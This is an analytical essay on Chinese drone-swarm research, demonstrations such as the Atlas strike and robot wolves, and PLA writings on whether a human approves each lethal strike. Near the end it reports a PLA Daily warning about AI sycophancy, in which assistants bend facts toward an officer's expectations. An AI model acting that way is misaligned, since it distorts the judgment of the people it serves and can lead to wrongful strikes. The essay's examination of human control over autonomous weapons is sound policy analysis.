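Sun's drones depend on sharing what they see, which jamming prevents. *Review of Formation Coordination Methods for Unmanned Systems Under Communication Constraints* (2026), by Yao, Zhang and colleagues at the PLA's Army Engineering University, calls limited communication the key bottleneck for unmanned formations. A 2022 patent application from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, *Multi-unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative confrontation method and system, and storage medium*, criticized existing methods for not fitting real conditions and taking too long to decide.

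The best-known attempt to solve both problems is HG-STR (Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning), which Zhang, Fu and colleagues presented in May 2026 in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*. They did most of the work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and asked how a swarm can keep working together when its radio network breaks into pieces and targets appear, move and vanish.

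In HG-STR, each drone keeps a local record of the drones, targets and search areas around it. It also stores earlier observations, so a brief gap in its view does not make it switch back and forth between decisions. When messages get through, it selects the useful ones. The software then decides which drone takes which object and how much of its resources to commit, which covers searching, target assignment and the size of the strike.

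Zhang's team simulated a mission to find and strike targets in several areas. HG-STR completed 37.14 percent more of its tasks than traditional rule-based software. It made each decision in milliseconds, while algorithms that optimize the whole swarm at once took seconds. Even with very short radio range and weak connections, it succeeded in 94 percent of its tasks.

News coverage reported a different figure. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026), a report on a military news site, credits the researchers with a "100 percent kill rate" in simulation. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes 10 drones that found and eliminated all their assigned targets in an area 100 kilometers on each side. The abstract contains no such claim. Both figures can be right if the perfect score comes from runs with better radio links, but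 in that case it does not describe performance under jamming. DroneXL (2026) sensibly warned that a perfect score reflects the simulator as much as the software.

The size of that area matters more than the score. It is 10,000 square kilometers, about the size of Lebanon, or 1,000 square kilometers per drone. Almost anywhere near a real front, an area that large would contain roads, villages and many civilian vehicles. The ICRC demands that commanders judge every possible strike in advance, which no commander could realistically do over such an area.

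SOFX also quotes an anonymous defense expert in Beijing, who told the *South China Morning Post* that such swarms could one day enter a jammed area "with a single final order: find and kill them all". This would be an attack with a human outside the loop. But the expert was describing a possible future use, which the simulation did not test.

Zhang's team studied whether the drones could still cooperate when they could barely communicate with one another. The abstract mentions no operator, so it doesn't address what the drones should do after losing contact with one. A real swarm would need a rule for that situation, and HG-STR could work with either a cautious rule, such as finishing only the strikes that a person had already approved, or a permissive one.

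Still, the work makes it less convenient for a person to approve every change of target. If software can reassign targets in milliseconds, pausing for approval each time would lose most of its advantage over slower algorithms. An army could instead have a person approve the targets once and let the software reassign drones among them without further approval. But that approval would not cover new targets the swarm discovers during the mission, and a combined search and strike mission is meant to find such targets.

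According to SOFX, the researchers next want to test the algorithm in real flight, on the small computers that drones can carry, and make it handle delayed and corrupted messages. Even if they succeed, that would not show how well the drones recognize what they find.

### Learned rules that are hard to explain

A person can approve a strike with little idea why the software proposed it, and this problem grows as engineers replace handwritten rules with learned ones. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review of animal-inspired swarms, lists limited interpretability (difficulty working out why the software acts as it does) as a main engineering bottleneck, along with uneven perception of the surroundings and trouble balancing several goals.

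The review describes three ways to combine animal behavior with machine learning. Engineers can write the rules themselves, such as how strongly drones attract or repel one another, and let the software adjust the strengths. They can reward the drones for good results and let cooperative rules emerge. Or they can split the work into layers, which from top to bottom handle overall planning, group roles and individual actions.

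Emergent rules adapt best to surprises, but they have what the reviewers call "black-box" characteristics. The reviewers still recommend them for medium to large swarms in changing conditions. Those conditions include combat, so following this advice would mean using the least explainable software where a commander most needs to predict what it will do. Keeping a person in the loop would help only partly, because an operator shown a warm object under a tree can judge the picture but can't check the reasoning that ranked it above the other objects.

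The reviewers suggest a partial remedy, though they present it as a way to improve performance. Rules based on animal behavior would supply the starting strategy and the safety boundaries, and learning would refine behavior within those boundaries. People could in principle include limits on place, time and target type in these boundaries. Whether the software would stay within those limits under all conditions is a separate engineering question.

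The review opens with disaster response, environmental monitoring and deliveries, but one of the methods it compares has a completion rate above 91 percent for cooperative combat missions. The methods handle between three and 60 aircraft, far fewer than the hundreds the PLA talks about. The reviewers call for field tests and better virtual test environments to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

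### 930 filings against 60

The Journal counted more than 15 Chinese filings on swarm intelligence for every American one. The ratio rises to nearly 19 to one when American filings by Chinese organizations are excluded.

Some of that gap reflects how much China patents in general. China's patent office receives about three times as many applications as the American one across all fields, and Chinese universities have long rewarded staff for filing. Adjusting for volume alone lowers the ratio to about five to one, which is still a big lead and good evidence that many Chinese engineers are working on swarms.

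The search term "swarm intelligence" can mean a group of drones, but engineers also use it for a family of search algorithms that copy animals and apply to many kinds of problems. The bionic review cites a study that used a "grey wolf" algorithm to design an amplifier circuit. Unless the Journal's count screened out such work, some of the 930 filings may be unrelated to robots or weapons.

The Chinese and American governments can keep patents secret for national security reasons, and American defense companies may choose to keep a method secret rather than patent it. The public patent count therefore leaves out some of the most sensitive work on both sides, and outsiders don't know how much.

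The number of patent filings is close to useless for determining who decides to kill. It counts a filing about keeping formation in wind the same as one about choosing targets, and it doesn't show whether an operator has to approve an attack.

### Why no operator appears

The missing approval step could mean that Chinese engineers are building swarms that will kill without human permission. It could also mean that they are working only on how to make drones coordinate, and leaving the question of permission to whoever uses the result.

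There is a reasonable case for the darker reading. These systems are meant to act quickly and work with poor communications, and both abilities are most useful when the swarm doesn't have to wait for an operator. Sun's cycle runs continuously from sensor to attack. An approval step would not be hard to simulate. A researcher could make the swarm wait ten seconds for each answer, have the simulated operator refuse some requests, and measure how many attackers got through. None of the Chinese papers and patents above describes such an experiment. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the whole subject into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intentions, planning tasks and choosing maneuvers, with no part for permission to attack.

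The narrow reading explains more of the details. To compare two algorithms fairly, an engineer has to hold everything else constant, and a human operator's performance would vary from day to day. The funding also supports this reading. Sun's team lists grants only from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main civilian science fund, so there may have been no military customer to specify who approves what. Similar methods also appear in work with harmless aims. *基于集群围捕的非合作无人机反制方法*, a Beihang study on countering stray drones by surrounding them with a swarm, has several drones predict an intruder's path and capture it intact to keep civilian airspace safe.

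In the opening lines of the 2021 hawk and dove patent, Beihang's inventors define a drone as an "unmanned platform and manned system", a stock phrase meaning that the aircraft is empty but people are still part of the larger system. They then describe a method in which those people do nothing. The phrase is not a promise of human control, but it does show how an engineer can assume there is an operator without mentioning one again.

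The lack of discussion of human control in these papers and patents is weak evidence that the researchers intend to remove it, but better evidence of their priorities. They work on speed, coordination and lost messages, and have not treated an operator's judgment as part of the design.

The simulations are even weaker evidence that such a swarm would be safe to use without human approval. Each side knows who the enemy is, and there are no civilians, no surrendering soldiers and no fuel trucks that resemble missile launchers. A simulated drone can therefore miss a target, but it can't kill the wrong person. HG-STR failed to complete its mission in 6 percent of its tasks, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software would mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

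The papers do show that software can perform every step from target assignment to a second strike, at least in simulation, and that engineers have begun to make this work with weak radio links. An army could easily add human approval to most of these designs. In Sun's cycle, for instance, the attack starts when certain conditions are met, and an operator's consent could be one of them. The army could later remove that condition just as easily, and observers would not be able to tell from watching the drones fly.

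## What the public demonstrations show

Unlike the simulations, films of Chinese swarms show real launchers and drones working outdoors, at least under favorable conditions. They show much less about who approves a strike, partly because of their intended audience. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026), a preview of the December show in Zhuhai, describes the display as a show of strength for the Chinese public and foreign governments, intended partly to promote exports. Footage of an officer checking a list of targets would impress few of those viewers, so its absence from a film is little evidence that no human approves the strikes.

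### Truck launchers and large swarms

In October 2020 CETC, the state-owned electronics company, released footage of an armored truck with 48 launch tubes. Janes (2020), a defense publisher, described drones forming a small swarm and making a simulated attack on a mock target. The drones sent images to an operator, so the operator could have looked at the target first, but nothing in the description indicates that the attack had to wait for approval. According to Janes, CETC had already claimed a world record with 119 drones in June 2017 and flown 200 that November.

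A newer launcher, the Swarm-2 ground combat vehicle, debuted at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 and also carries 48 drones. The technology site 3DTested says a related vehicle, Swarm I, launches all 48 simultaneously. But *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), state broadcaster CCTV's script for a film about Swarm-2, says the drones launch three seconds apart. At that rate, launching all 48 takes 2 minutes and 21 seconds, so DroneXL's description, "dozens of drones in minutes", is closer. The interval is meant to keep the drones from colliding, but it would also let a supervisor halt the launch after seeing what the first drones had found.

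On January 20, 2026, CCTV broadcast a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to Rediff, the broadcaster claimed that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles (at least five, at 48 drones per vehicle). The footage doesn't confirm that ratio. It showed more than one researcher watching the live status of "multiple drones" on a screen. Rediff also doesn't explain what "control" involved. It might mean approving each attack, or only starting the mission and being able to call it off.

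Each drone in the test could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society bulletin, count this role switching among the main features of the university's tests. It makes supervision harder because a drone that takes off as a scout can become an attacker in flight if it carries a warhead, so an operator can't safely watch only the drones assigned to strike.

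### The Atlas strike

The most informative film, which CCTV released on March 25, 2026, follows CETC's Atlas system from the search for a target to the impact. Atlas consists of the Swarm-2 launcher, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. For the test, its crew set up three similar-looking targets on a range. In *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English-language version of the film, the narrator says beforehand that the swarm's task is to destroy the target that represents a command vehicle. An engineer, Zhang Wei, then says that the swarm has identified this target autonomously and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". A drone locks on to the target and hits it.

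So people chose the type of target and the place, and the software identified the object that matched. It is unclear whether anyone had to confirm the match. Zhang speaks between the identification and the strike, which is when an approval would come, and CCTV's shot list includes an operator at work. Zhang may have been reporting an operator's decision or describing a process that didn't require one. The phrase "autonomous strike" doesn't rule out human approval, since it could describe a drone that steers itself to a target a person has just approved.

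Accounts of the order of events also differ. In CCTV's script, Atlas identifies the command vehicle and then opens the launcher. In the English-language version, the launcher is already open when Zhang announces the identification. We Are The Mighty, an American military site, describes reconnaissance drones taking off first to find the target. If the attack drones were still in their tubes when the target was identified, the crew could easily have approved or refused the strike before launch, but if they were already in the air, any refusal would have had to reach them by radio.

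CCTV says one operator can manage 96 drones, or two full launchers. The strike itself involved far fewer. The shot list includes one drone hitting one target, followed by drones in flight and an animation of a swarm. In the formation the film describes, the upper drones contain an area, the middle ones search and circle, and the lower ones wait to replace losses. The narrator compares the operator to someone holding nearly 100 kites on a single line. The comparison is a good one because a person with one line can pull in all the kites but can't steer them individually.

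The test is also weak evidence of how well the software recognizes targets, because a random guess among three objects would be right a third of the time and CETC chose which run to show.

Outside analysts have mostly taken the film seriously. Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* considers it better evidence of how China means to fight than a parked vehicle would be, because it shows search, launch and attack in one sequence. The article argues that software has to coordinate a swarm where human control of dozens of aircraft would be "too slow, too fragile or too limited". That is true of steering, but it doesn't mean a person would be too slow to approve the single target in the film.

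Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, finds some support for CETC's 96-drone claim in similar claims by China's civilian drone industry. This support is fairly weak, since companies looking for military customers have the same reason to exaggerate. Hosford also quotes the engineers saying that the drones can finish a mission "even with zero signal" and operate "entirely on their own without human controls". If CETC had already achieved this, Atlas could fight with a human outside the loop. But in *Inside China's Drone Swarm* the narrator introduces both abilities with the words "the goal is". 3DTested's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*, which relies on the *South China Morning Post*, also describes full autonomy as something the researchers hope to achieve. Full autonomy is therefore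 probably still an ambition.

### Armed robot wolves

The robot wolves have appeared on film several times, and more than one company makes them. Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* describes a July 2025 drill in which the 70-kilogram model from China South Industries Group, first shown at the 2024 air show, worked beside infantry. Soldiers in camouflage suits flew the supporting drones by video link on reconnaissance and mock suicide attacks, so the drones were not autonomous. Arab News' *Dogs of war* (2025) reports that a CCTV film the following month presented armed wolves as a way to replace soldiers in dangerous conditions.

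In March 2026 state media showed a newer generation of robot wolves in simulated urban combat. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026) reports a top speed of 15 kilometers per hour and describes the robots sharing information, coordinating with drones and carrying out precise strikes. *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News, puts their number at over 100. In the joint drill shown in *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, four groups of wolves fought simulated targets alongside flying guns, which then had to shoot at balloons and bottles.

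The clearest statement about human control in any of these demonstrations is 3DTested's report that the robot wolves can identify and target by themselves but still need human confirmation before a strike. The report is secondhand, CGTN's short text omits the claim, and it is unclear how careful the confirmation would be. A soldier can direct the pack by voice, with a glove or with a control stick mounted on a rifle, and someone holding that rifle in a street fight won't have long to study a picture.

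Atlas may not follow the same rule. Wolves move slowly and close to Chinese soldiers, so the PLA has a strong reason to require an operator's approval before they fire, and the operator may be near enough for the radio to keep working. Neither is true of a swarm far behind enemy lines. Other armies may not keep the rule even for the wolves. Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026) reports that China North Industries Group is offering three models abroad, including one for strikes. A foreign buyer could presumably ask for different settings.

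### What happens on link loss

If jamming cuts the links between drones, they may search the same ground twice or attack the same target. If it cuts only their link to the operator, they may keep cooperating normally, with nobody able to stop them.

Much of the Chinese engineering work is about keeping drones in contact with one another. *Visually oriented flight and coordination of unmanned aerial vehicle swarms* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that drones coordinate by sight, somewhat as birds do, when radio is unavailable. *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (Gan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes moving "control authority" within the swarm when drones fail. The term refers to running the network, not to permission to fire.

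Designers can set rules for what a swarm does when it loses contact with its operator, but each rule has a drawback. Returning home is cautious but lets an enemy defeat the whole swarm with a jammer, and circling works only until the batteries run low. A swarm that continues its task might only search, finish strikes a person has already approved, or attack new targets as it finds them. If it attacks, the operator can no longer veto the strike.

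A drone flying at 30 meters per second might be three kilometers from a command vehicle when jamming begins. Twenty seconds later, a bus stops beside the vehicle. An operator with a working link would still have 80 seconds to call off the attack, but if the link is lost, the bus's arrival will stop the attack only if the software recognizes the bus and has instructions to abort.

The effect of jamming also depends on what the drones do when they receive no reply from an operator. If they need approval before each strike, jamming prevents any strike not yet approved. If they attack unless an operator vetoes the strike, jamming removes the only safeguard, and the human is no longer on the loop but out of it. The two designs would look identical in footage filmed with a good radio link.

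Chinese sources consistently describe swarms that keep operating when their communications are disrupted. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, told CCTV that drones facing interference could plan their own paths and keep searching an area, Rediff reports. Xiang was not quoted as saying they could also attack. CETC's research institute claims in its September 2026 assessment, which Liang summarizes, that swarms of identical drones can recover from communication disruptions by themselves, but it does not explain what they may do in the meantime. The goal stated in the Atlas film goes furthest. Drones would complete tasks together without signals, and the task shown was a strike. None of these accounts mentions returning or holding. They also leave open whether a swarm that has lost its operator may attack, the most important question for human control.

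Distance gives engineers another reason to let drones make decisions themselves. At the December 2026 air show, a state-owned company plans to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometers away, through a control system called Hongshan. The military commentator Song Zhongping calls autonomous decision-making at the far end essential to make up for satellite delay (Liang, 2026, *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*). Delay is a good reason to let drones avoid obstacles by themselves but a poor reason to let them choose targets, because even a satellite in a high geostationary orbit adds only about half a second to an exchange, far less than a person needs to judge a target.

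### One operator and 200 strikes

Suppose one operator supervises 200 drones, each with its own target, and takes 10 seconds to approve each strike. Approving all 200 strikes would take about 33 minutes. By then, the mobile targets may have left, and many of the drones may have been shot down or run short of power.

A real swarm would probably need fewer approvals, because some drones scout, jam or wait in reserve, and several may attack the same target. With 50 targets, the approval time falls to a little over 8 minutes. Adding operators would shorten it further, but approving all 200 strikes within one minute would take 34 people, losing most of the labor the swarm was meant to save. If each of the 48 drones on one Swarm-2 truck needed its own approval, a lone operator would have cleared about 14 by the time the last one took off.

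An operator with that many drones therefore has to approve more than one strike at a time. One possibility is to approve groups of targets. If the software presents ten groups of 20 and the operator spends 30 seconds on each group, the review takes five minutes. The operator still sees every object and could remove one from the list, but has an average of 1.5 seconds for each and could easily miss a fuel truck among 19 launchers.

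Approving an *area* is quicker still. An operator might make a single decision to allow attacks on military vehicles within one square kilometer for half an hour. But the operator no longer sees the objects before the drones strike them, and someone may drive into the area ten minutes after the approval. The operator can at least check beforehand that the area contains no village or main road.

The operator gives up the most control by approving a target type wherever the swarm finds it. An operator who permits attacks on "command vehicles" doesn't know where each strike will happen or who will be nearby, so nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm of a particular strike, as the rule of proportionality requires. The decision rests on the stored target profile and a guess about where matches might turn up.

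The Atlas test limited the target by both type and area, to one command vehicle in one strike zone. Because these limits were so narrow, the crew knew almost everything about the strike before launch, and their control could have been quite meaningful even if nobody gave final approval. If the same order covered a whole city, the crew would know very little about the strike in advance.

Software may also draft the overall strike plan. According to Liang, Hongshan can use AI to generate such plans from reconnaissance. An officer who approves one has authorized the attack, but the software has selected the options the officer sees and grouped the targets. To judge the plan properly, the officer would need to know what the software left out, and finding out would use up some of the time the software saves.

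### What staged footage leaves out

Everything the drones and robots attack in these films is a prop, so the footage, like the simulations, includes no civilians and nobody trying to surrender. The January test included electromagnetic interference, but Rediff's account doesn't indicate how strong it was or whether the drones also had to attack. In the assessment that Liang reports, CETC's institute claims that swarms can screen targets and see through camouflage, but admits that they still need to get better at detecting small targets in cluttered surroundings. A person beside a parked car in a busy street would be such a target. The institute also describes keeping mixed groups of air, ground and sea drones working under heavy jamming as an unsolved problem.

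The films also leave out the approval rules, which might be stricter than the technology requires. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's newspaper criticize arrangements in which troops seek approval "level by level" before striking. A swarm operator might also have to wait for approval, and a film that cuts from a screen to an explosion would not show that step.

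### How far swarms had reached ordinary units

As of early December 2026, no known public footage or report shows an ordinary PLA combat unit attacking with a swarm of dozens of armed drones. A military university ran the January test. An engineer presented the Atlas strike, and a technician manages the 96 drones in that film. CETC was already testing a 48-tube truck in 2020, so the gap between a working prototype and visible use by troops has been long.

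Ordinary units use drones. A clip in China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat, with no mention of a swarm. Morris and colleagues find it especially notable that the PLA now includes drone warfare in its annual training requirements, where it used to hold one-off exercises. This is a real change in how the PLA trains, but most of the drone training doesn't require swarm software.

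In the public record, ordinary units mostly encounter swarms as targets. In the navy drill that CCTV showed on January 4, 2026, several waves of attack drones played the enemy, and the crews being trained fired at them. Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi, in *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, describe an exercise in which a brigade needed both guns and missiles to destroy only 11 or 12 commercial-type drones. In November 2026, The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* reported that PLA brigades were still experimenting with defenses.

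The robot wolves seem to be further along. In Defense Mirror's account of the 2025 drill, a soldier says frontline companies are learning to use "newly commissioned unmanned equipment", which suggests that at least one such unit had received them. TVB News calls the wolves mass-produced. But OODA Loop's *Inside China's AI 'wolf pack' drones built with Taiwan conflict in mind* summarizes an analysis in which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the PLA as still testing them. These accounts are compatible if the army has bought a batch and given it to a few units to try out.

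The PLA may well have done the same with swarm launchers without announcing it. But in September, CETC's institute was still calling for more demonstrations and more realistic drills to make swarms ready for combat. It also complained of overlapping projects and too much hype in the industry. Small numbers of launchers in trial units would best fit the evidence, and the PLA could still be working out what it wants their operators to approve.

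## What Chinese military writings and tenders say about who decides

Any PLA rule on when an operator must approve a swarm's strikes would probably be in an operating manual, but the PLA keeps most of its manuals secret. Outsiders have to rely on what Chinese officers and researchers publish and on the requests that PLA units send to companies.

### Three levels of autonomy

Chen and Stewart examined Chinese concepts for drones in an April 2025 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center. Their table divides autonomy into three levels. At the middle level, drones need human intervention to carry out a strike, and at the highest, they act on their own understanding of the commander's intent. Most of the concepts are at the middle level, but Chen and Stewart report that swarms are expected to move to the highest.

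The middle level probably has a human in the loop, but "human intervention" could mean anything from approving each target to pressing a launch button.

The highest level is harder to interpret because it refers to "commander's intent". Armies use the term for a short statement of what an operation should achieve, which lets a subordinate adapt when the plan fails. A commander might tell a lieutenant to stop the missile launchers in a valley from firing on a port. If the lieutenant found a launcher overturned in a ditch and its crew walking away, the lieutenant would probably see that the order no longer required an attack. A swarm given the same order would rely on its target profiles and whatever rules its engineers wrote. Better software may interpret such orders more as the lieutenant would, since language models already follow quite vague instructions, but the program would still be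 making the engagement decision itself.

At the highest level, nobody has to approve a swarm's strike before it happens. A person could still watch the swarm and call it off, so this level doesn't necessarily put humans outside the loop.

Chen and Stewart also found little on the matter in the PLA's top-level doctrine. Without a clear statement there, the expectation about swarms is best read as a forecast of where the technology is going, and the PLA could still decide to keep an approval step.

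Other reviews of Chinese writings also find an ambition to advance in drone swarms. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from an American research organization, covers writings from 2019 through 2024 and finds an intent to speed up work in a field where China has largely lagged, particularly in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms. ISW's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) traces PLA discussion of one command node coordinating dozens of drones back to at least 2020. A year later, the PLA identified swarms as an area where it could aim to surpass the United States. However, "coordinating" drones covers flight paths and target assignment, and a command node can include an officer, so this discussion does not establish whether a human would make the lethal decisions.

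### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls the larger theory behind these plans intelligentized warfare. Chinese writers describe modernization as three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplies modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatization connects them through networks, and intelligentization adds AI. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Xi Jinping called in 2017 for basic mechanization and progress toward informatization by 2020.

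*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes two linked concepts in Chinese military theory for how to win. "System destruction warfare" means paralyzing an enemy by striking the nodes that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to help find the weak points in that system and hit them.

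A swarm suits this idea because it can look for several nodes at once. Most nodes are objects, which are easier to identify as lawful targets than people are. But command posts are full of people and are often in ordinary buildings.

Both concepts emphasize fast decisions but leave open who makes them. Software might prepare a strike in seconds for an officer to approve, or it might also carry out the strike. The Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco, takes the first approach. In a PLA exercise described in Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, the system sent out drones, used their data to track targets, drew up strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. According to the company's video at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, it did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands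 to fire.

That exception is some evidence of human control, because a company trying to impress buyers with automation had little reason to invent a human step. Still, the officer who gives the command is responding to a plan that software wrote for targets it tracked, and it is unclear whether each follow-up strike needed a new command.

Research on urban warfare seems to go further. According to CSET's summary of The Diplomat's analysis, it aims for strikes with minimal human oversight. Engineers have a technical reason to want this in cities, because concrete blocks radio signals and a drone that enters a building may lose contact with its operator almost at once. The analysis highlights a CSET report, so it isn't fully independent of CSET's own work. It also doesn't conflict with Norinco's video, since an army can buy a system that waits for a fire command while funding research into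 one that doesn't.

### Four ways to command a swarm

Where a person can step in depends partly on which of four basic arrangements the swarm uses to divide its work: central, hierarchical, consensus-based or emergent.

Under central command, every drone sends its sensor data to one controller, which plans for the whole swarm and sends back tasks. If thirty drones are searching a valley, the controller has the full target list before any of them receives an order to attack. An operator can read the list, remove a fuel truck, and approve the rest. This arrangement makes approval easiest, but it needs steady radio contact with every drone.

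Hierarchical command puts leader drones in charge of small groups, say five leaders with five followers each. The operator then reads five short lists that the leaders' software has already filtered. If one leader loses contact, its group may carry on with the last order while the other four groups still respond to the operator, so the same swarm could have a human in the loop for 24 drones but not for the remaining six.

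In a consensus-based swarm, the drones exchange messages until they agree on a plan through a vote or an auction, so an operator has no plan to approve until then. A designer can require the operator's consent before the drones carry out the plan, provided that at least one drone can reach the operator.

Drones that vote on whether a warm shape is a launcher will tend to make the same mistake if they run the same software with the same target profile, though their different viewing angles do help. An operator who treats agreement among ten such drones as ten independent confirmations will be far too confident.

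In emergent coordination, the drones have no shared plan. Each follows simple rules about its neighbors and surroundings, as starlings do, and the group's behavior results from their combined actions. An operator can set the rules, area and time limit beforehand, or broadcast an order to stop. The designer could also require each drone to get permission before it strikes, but the operator would then face the thirty separate requests that a swarm is supposed to avoid.

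None of the four arrangements determines whether a human must approve an attack. A swarm that flies by emergent rules could still keep its warheads locked until an operator releases them, and a centrally commanded swarm could attack every target on its list without anyone having read the list.

Jamming pushes designers toward consensus and emergence because both can work without a constant link to headquarters. *After Drones Gain a "Smart Brain"* (Tu, Song and Yang, 2026), an article in the PLA's official newspaper, describes a "leaderless swarm" design from the American company L3Harris. The drones in this design can keep dividing tasks and advancing the operation after the enemy has destroyed the command platform.

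### The commander's final say

The newspaper PLA Daily comes closest to giving the Chinese military's public position on who should decide. It belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and prints nothing without institutional approval. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 through June 2026, about 57,000 of which dealt with AI, command or Party control.

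Lim counted articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations. They rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while articles about AI rose about 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. This reassurance has therefore become somewhat more common relative to AI coverage, even as the paper has grown more enthusiastic about AI.

The count comes from combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". It measures how often the paper uses such language, not what officers privately think, and Lim treats the articles as evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity.

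The institution's commitment is less clear than it appears from the numbers. The articles Lim describes usually justify the commander's role by saying that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. That argument is about who is responsible for an attack, and an officer can be responsible for an attack after approving only the launch. The paper describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. That description would fit a swarm that needs approval for every strike, but it would also fit one that attacks by itself under an officer's supervision, at least while the radio works.

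Tu, Song and Yang express the same uncertainty in an article PLA Daily printed in July 2026. They ask whether armies have set clear and reliable rules as algorithms take over key parts of an attack. They also describe how an advanced drone might wait behind enemy lines, find a valuable target, attack without orders from the rear and assess the damage. A human would be outside the loop for the whole attack. Yet they conclude that algorithms remain auxiliary tools and cannot replace humans in making the final decision.

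Those two passages are consistent only if the final decision can come before the drone finds its target. Otherwise, the writers are describing a capability they don't think an army should use, or they haven't resolved the conflict. The article never specifies what a drone should do if nobody has approved the particular target.

Tu, Song and Yang warn that an algorithm's misjudgment could cause catastrophic accidental harm, that enemies could penetrate the drones' networks, and that commanders may see what the software decided without understanding why. They consider today's systems to be in transition from auxiliary tools to units with limited autonomy. They also see a benefit for civilians, because a drone that compares infrared and radar signals before attacking is harder to fool than one with a single sensor. That is a fair point about decoys and camouflage, but comparing signals helps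 less when a civilian truck resembles a military one.

All of the article's examples are foreign, including American, Turkish, Indian and Russian systems, and it ran in the website's section on foreign militaries. Writing about foreign weapons lets Chinese officers discuss a sensitive problem without criticizing China's own weapons. It also means the warning contains no information about how any Chinese drone works.

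Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, describes another 2026 PLA Daily article that is relevant to the quality of human approval. The newspaper called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. For example, an officer who expects to find launchers in a valley might ask an AI assistant whether the warm shapes there are launchers, and the assistant might supply reasons to think so. If the officer then approved the strike, a human would have formally made the decision, but the assistant's bias could have influenced it. This concern applies mainly to chatbots and planning tools, since the recognition software on a small drone does not converse with a user.

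Lim also sees a problem with the human commanders themselves. On January 24, 2026, China announced investigations of two of its most senior officers: Zhang Youxia, a deputy to Xi on the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim argues that Xi doesn't fully trust the army's competence, so he removes commanders and hopes that AI will compensate for their weaknesses. If so, the PLA is running short of the experienced commanders whose judgment it praises.

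The argument about motives is plausible but hard to test, because the PLA would probably want AI even if it trusted its officers. It also applies more to plans and campaigns than to the operator of a drone swarm, since a shortage of generals doesn't by itself remove the technician who can press "approve".

### The argument over Ukraine's Delta

PLA Daily has also begun to print arguments for giving frontline commanders more freedom. DroneXL counts at least four such articles since July 30, 2026. The first called "mission command" the basic mode of distributed operations. Mission command is the Western practice of giving subordinates an objective and letting them choose the method. According to that article, dispersed units that receive no orders in real time must decide for themselves while following their superior's intent.

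On October 18, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that rigid command arrangements in recent wars had made forces miss opportunities. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again when conditions settle. They also pointed out that long-range weapons can find and destroy large, fixed headquarters. A unit that already has authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

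On November 2, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the PLA's Air Force Research Institute published an article discussing Delta, software that gives Ukrainian units a shared picture of the battlefield. They wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower." By their account, troops may hit a target without asking for further approval if it lies inside their assigned area and a superior delegated the authority beforehand.

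These writers want to move authority from senior officers to junior ones. None of the proposals DroneXL describes would let software make an engagement decision. A lieutenant allowed to strike without calling headquarters would still look at the target and decide. The debate is mostly a complaint about paperwork and rank, though readers could easily mistake it for a case for autonomous weapons.

Suppose a request to strike a moving launcher passes through four levels of command and each takes two minutes. At 40 kilometers per hour, the launcher would travel more than five kilometers while the request was pending. If one operator could decide alone in ten seconds, it would move only about 110 meters. Removing the upper levels saves nearly eight minutes, and removing the operator as well saves ten more seconds. Those ten seconds matter against incoming missiles, or when an operator has hundreds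 of targets to judge, but they would rarely matter against a single launcher.

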